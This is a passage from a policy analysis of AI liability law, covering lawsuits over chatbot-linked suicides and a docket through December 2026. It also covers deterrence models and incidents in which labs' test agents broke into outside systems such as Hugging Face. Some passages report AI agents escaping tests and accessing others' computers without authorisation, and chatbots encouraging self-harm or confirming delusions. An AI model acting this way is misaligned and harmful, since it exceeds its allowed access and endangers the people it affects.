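The best precedent for the families is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss it. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, explains that the judge let the product claims proceed where they concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the chatbot's messages. Lawyers disagree about whether the judge decided that the chatbot was a product. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* reads the ruling that way, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The second reading is safer, because the ruling only allowed the case to continue and the parties settled before a decision on the merits.

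Focusing on design also helps plaintiffs against two other defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from claims over what other people post, and labs may try to extend it to what their models write. Labs can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to accept the speech argument at that early stage.

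Product liability would do little to help the hosting company, because the lab was still testing the agent and had not sold it to anyone. The company would probably have to prove negligence instead. It would have good evidence if the lab had ignored alerts or restarted a test soon after a failed repair, as OpenAI did in July.

### Causation and shared blame

Causation should be the easiest part of the case for the hosting company to prove, provided it can get the lab's logs. Nobody can fully explain why a model took a particular step, but the law may not require an explanation. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact without examining the software. A court could reason the same way about an attack that began on a lab's own test servers.

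A California statute, AB 316, also stops a lab from blaming the agent. According to Common Dreams, anyone who faces a civil suit over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in defence that the system acted autonomously. But the statute does not make the lab liable. The lab can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or claim comparative fault, meaning that someone else was partly to blame and should bear part of the loss. In the invented case, the lab might say that the hosting company had left passwords unsecured.

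The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* have a harder time. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a court filing in which OpenAI blamed the death on Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025) reports that the company also pointed to its terms of use, which forbid users to seek advice on self-harm and warn them not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of information. The family can reply that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards may fail in long conversations, which makes it harder to call the danger unforeseeable.

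What a lab could be made to pay depends heavily on what else was going on in the victim's life. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, has relatively strong facts, at least by its lawyers' account. Tech Justice Law (2026) states that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. By contrast, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions, had been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol.

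The case for causation is weakest when a user commits a crime against someone else. In the Florida State cases, the victims' families say that ChatGPT helped the gunman with weapons and timing. According to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI said the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company has since argued in court that it is not liable for a criminal's use of such facts and that ChatGPT is not a product.

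Responsibility is easiest to assign when a lab runs its own test on its own servers. Once a business uses an agent, the cloud provider, the firm that customised the model and the employee who gave the instruction may all share responsibility, and each can blame the others. Anthropic's three July cases fall between these situations because an outside partner had built the tests. Shared responsibility can also help a plaintiff by adding a richer defendant. The judge in *Garcia* kept Google in the case because of its part in developing Character.AI, as Campbell reported in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025).

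### Which losses count

The hosting company has lost $2.4 million, but it may recover only the $400,000 in a negligence suit because the lost sales are a purely financial loss. It might therefore try claims that do not depend on negligence.

One is breach of contract. Reddit is suing Anthropic for collecting its users' posts to train Claude. In March 2026 a federal judge held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's claims, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims* (2026). In September a judge let most of the suit proceed, including a claim that Anthropic had broken Reddit's user agreement. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) reports that the judge rejected Reddit's claim for trespass to chattels as pleaded but let Reddit amend it. That tort covers interference with someone's movable property, which can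 include servers.

Reddit's case is only a partial guide to lawsuits over break-ins. Reddit says that Anthropic chose to collect the posts and continued after being told to stop, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents inside Hugging Face. A contract claim also requires that someone accepted the site's terms, and an agent that gets in through a security flaw may never have accepted them.

The other candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Common Dreams notes that it carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison and also lets victims sue for qualifying damage or loss. A civil case usually requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which the hosting company's repair bill easily exceeds. But a victim can sue only if someone has violated the statute, and the basic offence is to access a computer intentionally or knowingly without authorisation.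 If the lab did not know what its agent was going to do, the lab may not have violated the statute.

AB 316 removes a defence from civil suits, but a plaintiff suing under a federal statute must still prove any state of mind that the statute requires. The hosting company's best argument would be that a lab that restarts a test after watching agents escape knows well enough what will happen next. Common Dreams calls for a federal court to decide soon who is responsible in such cases.

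The parents do not have this problem, because the law has long compensated families for wrongful death. Plaintiffs who survive may find it harder to win compensation. Mondaq's article on generative AI describes how a New York federal court dismissed claims over gambling addiction because, it held, the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Two people who sued OpenAI in October say that ChatGPT made them psychotic. They sued in California, but a court that followed New York's rule might refuse to compensate a purely psychological injury.

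### Collecting the money

A settlement does not guarantee payment. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. These suits included *Garcia* and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The court in *Garcia* gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nine months later, Character.AI went bankrupt with nothing paid. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that draws on Reuters, adds that the settlements were still not final and that their amounts are unknown. The families may now have to wait with other creditors to be paid, although the bankruptcy does not automatically end their claims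 against Google.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all pay the hosting company or the parents. A large lab's ability to pay would be in doubt only after a disaster with a great many victims.

### The same two cases in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Axios reports that it will make it easier to get compensation when defective commercial AI software causes harm. The directive lists software as a product, so the parents would not have to prove that point, which OpenAI is contesting in California. They would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it would also help a survivor of psychosis.

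It deals with opaque models. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

The hosting company would gain nothing, because only individuals can claim under the directive. The older rules still cover products already on sale, and each member state has to write the new ones into its own law, so European judgments against a lab will take some time.

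### The docket in December 2026

By early December 2026, no court had awarded damages in any of the main cases below, and only *Garcia* had reached even a provisional settlement.

| Case | Harm alleged | Latest step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled in principle in January 2026, unpaid in October, sum undisclosed | F-NEWS |
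| *Raine v. OpenAI*, 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old | In a coordinated California proceeding | The Volokh Conspiracy |
| Florida State University suits, from May 2026 | Two deaths and other injuries in a shooting | OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the amended claims | Mathur-Ashton |
| Tumbler Ridge suits, April and September 2026 | Deaths and injuries in a shooting | OpenAI disputed its duty to warn in November | Field |
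| Eight state suits, 14 October 2026 | Misleading safety claims, misuse of children's data | Newly filed | Bernard and Hendrix |
| *Reddit v. Anthropic*, 2025 | Unauthorised collection of posts | Most claims survived in September 2026 | National Law Review |

Even the opening stage of a lawsuit can take months, as it has in the Florida State cases. OpenAI asked for dismissal in September and October, the plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked again in November, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026). In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI has also argued that the suits belong in British Columbia.

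*Raine* is one of a growing group of suits against OpenAI. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 such suits so that they could share pretrial work (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* estimates that the main legal questions in these cases will probably reach the appeal courts before 2030.

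Some rulings have gone against OpenAI without deciding whether it did wrong. In April a federal judge let two suits over the Soelberg deaths both proceed, one for Soelberg's estate and one for his mother's, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. Courts can act much faster when a plaintiff asks for an order to prevent harm. That month a woman sued OpenAI because her former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. About a week later a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

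### Who will enforce the law

Bessent's reliance on liability assumes that somebody will bring cases. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. President Trump has gone further, saying the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

Attorney General Todd Blanche, who heads that department, told Bloomberg in September that he would not do "regulation by prosecution" against AI companies that were not violating a statute (reprinted in Townhall, 2026). On 27 September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had misused government sites, Blanche said that the country did not need new AI laws because existing ones covered bad actors.

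Blanche's refusal is reasonable on its own, since prosecutors should not charge people who have broken no law. But the CFAA requires intent, so it is doubtful that a lab violates it when its agent hacks someone without being told to. A department that acts only on clear violations will therefore probably not act on most of these break-ins, and if Congress takes Blanche's advice, the statute will not change.

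Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation of leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ferguson is skeptical of new regulation and has warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later breaks it. The investigation may therefore change how labs behave without costing them much money.

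State attorneys general seem more likely to make a lab pay. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida brought a similar suit in June, and its attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation over the Florida State shooting.

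A deception claim avoids several obstacles that stop private plaintiffs. The state can win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. So far, the states have mostly sued over what OpenAI told parents and other users. The eight suits also cite the Hugging Face break-in, but only Iowa's includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests its agents. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the break-in.

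### Whether the courts have only begun

Critics of the liability-first policy argue that penalties do not deter labs if nobody imposes them. Common Dreams argues that a single serious prosecution would change the labs' conduct almost overnight, but that one is unlikely because many officials own shares in AI companies and a collapse in those shares could hurt the whole economy. The critics' argument would hold even if every official acted in good faith, because the CFAA requires intent and victims with small losses have little reason to sue. None of the suits in the table was filed by a company that an agent broke into.

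The reply is that this litigation is still new. *Garcia*, the first suit to blame a chatbot for a physical injury, is two years old, and the number of coordinated cases against OpenAI has nearly tripled since February. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what new legislation would do while Congress is deadlocked. He sees firms like his as close to "private attorneys general".

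Supporters of this view can point to social media companies, which also relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the child regardless of the content it showed. The families make a similar claim about ChatGPT. However, Meta expects to win on appeal, and judges may decide that a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words than a social network's.

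The reply is convincing for harm to users. These plaintiffs are numerous and have suffered grave losses. They also have experienced lawyers and a legal theory that a jury has already accepted in a related field. A lab therefore cannot safely assume that it will keep paying nothing.

It is much less convincing for break-ins. The hosting company's difficulties come from the rules on intent and financial loss, and the courts could decide every pending chatbot case without changing those rules. If the company won on negligence, it would probably recover about $400,000, unless it also persuaded a jury that the lab's conduct was bad enough for punitive damages.

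## Calculating whether the expected payments deter

A company that might lose a lawsuit has a financial reason to spend money on safety, but only up to the amount it expects to save. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the standard model of this choice in the 1980s. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a firm keeps the following sum as low as it can:

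x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is the firm's spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that spending, h is the harm from an accident, y is the firm's assets, and q is the chance that the victim sues. If sued, the firm pays the smaller of h and y. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h, the spending on care plus the expected harm. If every victim sues and the firm can always pay, the firm's expected cost equals society's, and the firm takes the right amount of care. If some victims do not sue, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm takes too little care.

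For a lab considering a single precaution, the model becomes a comparison. The lab takes the precaution if

cost < fall in the chance of harm × chance of paying × smaller of damages and reachable assets ÷ (1 + r)^t

The chance of paying is the chance that someone traces the harm to the lab, the victim sues, and the court finds the lab liable. The calculation uses damages instead of harm because courts do not count every loss. Reachable assets are those that victims could collect from. The final term allows for delay, which Shavell's model leaves out. In that term, r is the yearly return the lab could earn on the money until it pays, and t is the number of years that takes.

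### A lab that skips a worthwhile precaution

Suppose a lab's agents will do $200 million of damage to outsiders unless the lab spends $60 million on better containment, which would prevent all of it. There is a 50% chance that someone traces the damage to the lab, a 40% chance that the victims then sue and a 50% chance that they then win. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that the lab pays, so its expected payment is $20 million. If it would pay in five years and can earn 15% a year until then, that expected payment is worth about $10 million today. The lab therefore saves $50 million by skipping the containment, while society as a whole loses a net $140 million.

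The figures are invented, and different ones can reverse the result.

| Situation | Traced | Sued | Found liable | Years to payment | Expected payment, in today's money | Takes the $60 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 50% | 40% | 50% | 5 | $10 million | No |
| Much faster courts | 50% | 40% | 50% | 1 | $17 million | No |
| Every incident traced | 100% | 40% | 50% | 5 | $20 million | No |
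| Strong claims | 90% | 80% | 60% | 3 | $57 million | No, narrowly |
| Strong claims, faster courts | 90% | 80% | 60% | 2 | $65 million | Yes |

Improving one factor does little while the others stay low. If payment comes after a five-year delay, the lab takes the precaution only if its overall chance of paying is above about 60%, whereas 30% would be enough if it had to pay at once.

Nobody can estimate these chances well for a real lab, because no court has yet awarded damages in the main cases against AI companies. For break-ins, though, an upper limit on the expected payment may be enough to tell whether it deters. The hosting company in the earlier example lost $2.4 million but could probably recover only $400,000 for negligence. Even a lab that was certain to cause the break-in and pay for it immediately would save only $400,000 in damages by preventing it. If pausing the test costs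 more than that, the threat of this suit doesn't make pausing worthwhile. If the lab has only a 10% chance of paying, its expected payment falls to $40,000.

### Raising damages to make up for escapes

One remedy is to raise damages in the cases firms lose to make up for the cases in which they escape liability. If a firm pays with probability q, a court can make its expected payment equal the harm, h, by setting damages at h ÷ q. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) uses this reasoning to justify damages above the victim's loss when injurers sometimes escape liability. A firm should therefore pay a multiple of the harm for dumping toxic waste at night, but not for an accident that everybody notices.

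In the example, the chance of paying is 10%, so the multiplier is ten and damages would be $2 billion. Damages would have to be about $4 billion to offset the five-year delay as well, unless the court added interest at the lab's own rate of 15%. But the lab would take this particular precaution once damages passed about $1.2 billion, or six times the harm.

To set the multiplier, the court has to know how likely the lab was to be held liable, and most of the evidence about that concerns cases that never reached a court. If the court assumes a 10% chance when the true chance is 50%, the lab's expected payment is $1 billion for $200 million of harm. Shavell warns that under strict liability, excessive damages lead firms to take wasteful precautions and to cut back on useful activities.

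Multiplied damages also increase the reward for hiding an incident. Suppose the lab can cut the chance that anyone traces the damage to it from 50% to 25%. Before allowing for delay, this lowers its expected payment by $10 million with ordinary damages and by $100 million with tenfold damages. Multiplying damages also has no effect on near misses that cause no loss.

### Harm larger than the lab can pay

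A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. In one of his examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only the $100 million.

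Suppose a frontier lab has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and victims could collect at most $100 billion from it. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Even if the lab were certain to lose in court and to pay at once, its expected loss would be only $100 million a year. It would therefore reject a precaution that removed the danger for $300 million a year, though the precaution would prevent more than three times that much expected harm. Higher damages would not help, because the lab would still lose only $100 billion even if a court awarded $10 trillion.

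The cap also removes the lab's reason to limit how bad a disaster becomes. A safeguard that halved the harm to $500 billion would be worth $500 million a year to society but nothing to the lab, which would lose everything in either case.

The cap can also keep the multiplier from working fully in smaller disasters. The same lab could pay for a $20 billion accident in full. But if it had only a 10% chance of having to pay, the right damages would be $200 billion, twice what it has. At that 10% chance, the lab couldn't pay the full multiplied damages for any harm above $10 billion.

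Shavell found that negligence is less vulnerable to the problem than strict liability, because a firm that takes enough care under a negligence rule pays nothing. Suppose a precaution costs the lab $80 million a year and halves the chance of the $1 trillion disaster. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the lab's expected payments by $50 million a year, so the lab rejects it. Under negligence, if courts regard the precaution as part of reasonable care, taking it eliminates the full $100 million a year in expected payments, so the lab takes it.

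This is a problem for Weil's argument that strict liability would make labs pay for all the harm they do. Labs could not pay in full for the largest disasters under any liability rule, and negligence might make them take more care than strict liability would. But that would require courts to know about the precaution and demand it, and Weil expects them to consider only established safety practices. Under negligence, the public would also bear the remaining risk, valued at $500 million a year in this case, and the lab would have no financial reason to do less of the risky activity.

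The assets that victims could collect from a lab may be worth much less than its valuation, which depends mostly on expected future profits that a disaster could wipe out. Borrowing can also reduce what victims could collect. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) models an entrepreneur who borrows against the firm's assets so that secured lenders are paid before accident victims if the firm goes bankrupt. If the lab in the example had pledged $70 billion of its $100 billion to lenders, victims could collect only $30 billion, and the lab's expected loss would fall to $30 million a year. In the model, such borrowing can still benefit society because of the incentives it creates when the amount borrowed is fixed, so a secured loan is weak evidence that a lab is trying to avoid paying victims.

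### What Character.AI's creditors could collect

Character.AI is much smaller than a frontier lab, but its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 shows how quickly reachable assets can shrink. The company was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In court papers, it estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, as Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to its technology, and the company was still looking for a buyer to keep its chatbot business running.

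The claimants include states as well as the families waiting for their settlements. In CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, a lawyer for 40 state attorneys general describes negotiations over a settlement of their own. Kentucky and Pennsylvania had already sued, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

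The published ranges allow a rough estimate of what a claimant could collect. If the company had $100 million in assets and $50 million in liabilities, it could pay everyone in full. At the other end of the ranges, it would have $50 million to cover $100 million of debts. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so two more months at that rate would leave about $32 million, or 32 cents for each dollar owed. Secured lenders and bankruptcy lawyers would normally collect first, so an ordinary claimant could receive even less. The company may also have underestimated its liabilities, because nobody knows what the undecided lawsuits would cost.

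The bankruptcy also gives some support to people who think lawsuits are a serious threat. CNA reports that Character.AI blamed legal expenses as well as the cost of computing power and staff, and it had not yet paid the families anything. The expense of being sued therefore includes lawyers' bills, which a lab pays sooner than damages and is much more certain to face. F-NEWS judges that neither the lawsuits nor the cost of servers alone explains the collapse.

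Several of the people who ran the company had left. Google rehired the company's founders in 2024, according to Mint, and Disney later made the company's former chief executive Disney's chief technology officer. Shareholders and creditors bore the losses. Google, the founders' current employer, may still have to pay because it is a defendant in some of the families' suits.

### Shavell's four criteria

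Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would escape being sued, and what each method costs to run. He concludes that liability is suited to typical accidents, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct controls. Frontier AI poses both kinds of danger, so a single score on these criteria for the whole industry would be misleading.

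| Criterion | Harm to chatbot users | Break-ins by agents | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Favours liability | Favours liability | Unclear |
| Ability to pay | Favours liability | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
| Chance of escaping suit | Slightly favours liability | Favours regulation | Favours liability |
| Administrative cost | Unclear | Unclear | Favours regulation |

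Labs usually know more than officials, because they have the logs, know their own models and can estimate what a safeguard would cost. Weil argues that governments' limited expertise strengthens the case for liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. But labs do not always use the information they have. OpenAI took eight days to discover the break-in at Hugging Face. A government may also know more about some catastrophic risks, such as what a hostile state would do with a stolen model. Shavell's model allows for firms underestimating a danger that officials understand better, in which case the firms take even less care than the weak threat of lawsuits would lead them to.

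The large labs could pay for most harm to users and for most break-ins by their AI agents. Their chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Families who have lost a child usually know which chatbot the child used, and experienced lawyers are willing to represent them. Companies may never find out that an agent broke into their systems, and two organisations knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them. A lab that caused a catastrophe would probably be sued, but the plaintiffs could not recover more than the lab's assets.

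Liability saves on administrative costs because courts spend money only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. Shavell notes that this saving may be large when accidents are unlikely. It is smaller than usual for frontier AI because a regulator would have only a few labs to supervise, and a San Francisco court is already handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. If a catastrophe led to perhaps millions of claims, handling them in separate suits would be enormously expensive.

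Shavell's model also shows when it is better to use both methods. Suppose one lab could cause $100 million of harm and another $400 million, but officials cannot tell which is which. They must set a single standard of care, which will be too strict for the safer lab and too lax for the other. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 ÷ (1 + x), where x is the lab's spending on care in millions of dollars. If each lab took the ideal amount of care, the combined cost of precautions and average harm for the two labs would be $58 million. The table gives this total under each policy, using the best possible standard for any policy that includes regulation.

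| Chance of paying after an accident | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $102 million | $61 million | $61 million |
| 50% | $61.6 million | $61.2 million | $60.4 million |
| 90% | $58.1 million | $61.2 million | $58.1 million |

At 10%, the threat of lawsuits is too weak to add anything to the standard. At 50%, liability alone makes the more dangerous lab spend $13 million on care, so officials can lower the standard from $14.8 million to $9 million, the right amount for the safer lab. At 90%, regulation adds almost nothing.

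The model generously assumes that officials know the average danger and enforce their standard perfectly. But if labs have a 10% chance of paying, any standard between about $4 million and $46 million of care would still do better than liability alone, so officials could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. At 50%, they would have almost no room for error. Weil's doubts about officials' knowledge therefore matter more when labs expect to pay more often.

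### What the calculation leaves out

Besides paying damages, a lab may lose customers, face tougher terms from investors, and struggle to keep or hire staff. Supporters of existing liability can fairly argue that these pressures close the gap between a lab's expected payments and the cost of a precaution. In the first worked case, that gap was $50 million. The lab has a 50% chance of being found out, so the gap would close if exposure cost it $100 million in lost business, which is half of one per cent of annual sales for a lab that sells $20 billion a year. Customers would also leave at once, without waiting for a court to find the lab liable.

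A lab might behave more cautiously than the expected payment in a single case suggests, because it does not know what courts will consider reasonable and one defeat would encourage other victims to sue. Shavell's 2005 survey explains that if courts sometimes misjudge how much care a firm took, the firm may take more care than the law requires, to be safe.

These pressures work best when the people at risk are customers who can see the danger. Shavell shows that if buyers know how risky each firm's product is, they choose the one with the lowest sum of market price and expected harm, so firms take the right amount of care even without liability. If buyers know only the industry's average risk, a safer firm cannot charge more, and without liability it has no reason to spend on care. A business choosing between AI models is probably closer to the second situation, since it cannot inspect the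 labs' incident logs. When a lab's own test harms a stranger, its customers may not mind as long as the product works.

Other pressures push labs towards less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the most detailed list. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in finding that liability alone falls short, but his main points do not depend on insurance. One is that AI companies share a reputation. If a lab caused an accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, people would lose trust in every AI company. The lab responsible would bear only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Labs also have too little reason to do safety research, because a lab pays the whole cost of a discovery that its rivals can copy.

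Trout also describes a race for market share that labs see as a matter of survival. This rivalry can stop liability from deterring them. Suppose the $60 million precaution also delays a new model by a month, and the lab loses $200 million to a competitor. The precaution then costs the lab $260 million, so the lab would skip it even if it were certain to pay immediately for all $200 million of harm. Yet most of the extra cost is not a loss to society, because the competitor's sales replace the lab's. If every lab had to take the same precaution, none would lose customers by doing so. This argument for a common rule applies even if courts work perfectly.

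The people who make a company's decisions may also have different interests from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's release may have left before a suit filed next year reaches judgment. Confident founders may underestimate the risk of accidents. If they think an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is, the threat of damages has a tenth of the effect it should. And if a company expects the government to rescue it after a disaster, it has less to lose than the full value of its assets.

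The argument that reputation and customers deter labs where lawsuits don't is fairly convincing for harm to users, because a parent can cancel a subscription and a school can ban a product. It is somewhat convincing for break-ins that become public, since OpenAI tightened its controls after the one at Hugging Face. But reputation, like a lawsuit, affects a lab only if someone catches it, and it cannot make a lab pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything the lab owns.

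### Signs that exposure is too low

Frequent payments to victims do not by themselves prove that a lab is careless. Under strict liability, even a firm that takes ideal care pays for the accidents it could not sensibly prevent. Nor does a lack of payments prove that it is careful. An official who cannot estimate the chances in the formula can look for other evidence:

- The lab worked out the price of a precaution and rejected it, though the price was well below the harm it would have prevented. Budgets and internal messages may show this, and a plaintiff or regulator can demand them.
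- Most of the lab's known incidents had victims who did not notice, could not tell who was responsible or had losses too small to justify a suit.
- The worst harm that the lab's own staff consider realistic is larger than its assets after secured lenders have taken their share.
- The lab takes more care where customers could be hurt than where only strangers could. Officials have to compare like with like here, because labs deliberately remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do. Weak barriers around such a test are better evidence than a missing safeguard inside it.
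- The lab shortens its safety tests when a competitor announces a release. Its expected damages have not changed, so the shorter tests suggest that they were too small to determine how long it tested.

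## Checking the calculation against what lawsuits have changed

If the deterrence calculation is right, lawsuits should have changed how companies protect chatbot users more than how they prevent break-ins. The main defendants in the families' suits, Character.AI and OpenAI, both changed their products after the suits began. Others were also pressing them to change at the time, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the suits caused the changes.

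### Product changes after the first AI suits

Character.AI announced measures to block sexual conversations with minors on the day in October 2024 that the family in *Garcia* sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such measures take more than a day to build, so the company had either planned them anyway or expected the suit. The measures may not have worked well. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* describes a filing in which Kentucky gives examples of the company's chatbots encouraging self-harm during 2025. It is unclear how those conversations came about, though the state alleges that at least some of the users were children.

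The company went much further a year later, announcing on 29 October 2025 that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that it would lose about 10% of its 20 million users, a real sacrifice for a company that was losing money. The company's statement cited news reports, questions from regulators and advice from safety experts and parents. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes several suits, an FTC inquiry into seven companies and a run of damaging press investigations. The day before the company's announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had made their own announcement about chatbots, and a Senate bill that month proposed to ban AI companions for minors.

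A company defending lawsuits has good reason not to credit them with a safety measure. The lawsuits also partly caused the official pressure. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that several states began investigating the company after a 2024 wrongful-death suit. That suit may have contributed to the ban by alerting officials, even if the prospect of paying damages did little. Fortune (2026) adds that the company's changes may protect it from further legal action, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

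But no court had ordered the ban. In the same October 2026 filing, 40 attorneys general warned that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer of the bankrupt company could reverse them. In early December a bidder won the auction for the platform, subject to court approval. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of under-18s.

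OpenAI moved faster, releasing parental controls about five weeks after the Raine family sued on 26 August 2025. Parents could switch off some features and receive a warning if the system detected acute distress, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The short gap is the best sign so far that a private lawsuit made an AI company act sooner, but OpenAI may already have been working on the controls, and the FTC also opened its inquiry that September.

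The larger change, ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026. It combined tools from the previous year with reminders to take a break and hours when the chatbot is unavailable, and OpenAI applies it to anyone whose age it estimates at under 18. By then, the change had many possible causes. Florida had sued in June, and a group of state attorneys reportedly opened an investigation days later, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens experience with stronger built-in safety protections*. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger guardrails, parental controls* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Meta's trial over harm to teenagers also began on 18 August.

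A judgment against one company can deter others that sell similar products, so OpenAI could learn from Meta's defeats as well as from its own lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI introduces ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) notes that a New Mexico court had ordered Meta to pay $942 million and to keep minors out of romantic or sexual exchanges with its AI chatbots.

| Change | Suit that preceded it | Gap | Other pressure at the time |
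|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: limits on sexual chats with minors, October 2024 | *Garcia* | Same day | Unclear |
| Character.AI: ban on open-ended chats for minors, October 2025 | *Garcia* | 12 months | FTC inquiry, state investigations, press reports, Senate bill |
| OpenAI: parental controls, September 2025 | *Raine* | 5 weeks | FTC inquiry |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Florida's suit | 2 months | State investigation, planned share sale, Meta's trial |
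| OpenAI: tighter network limits and automatic pauses, after July 2026 | None by an organisation that its agents had entered | Not applicable | Publicity about the Hugging Face breach |

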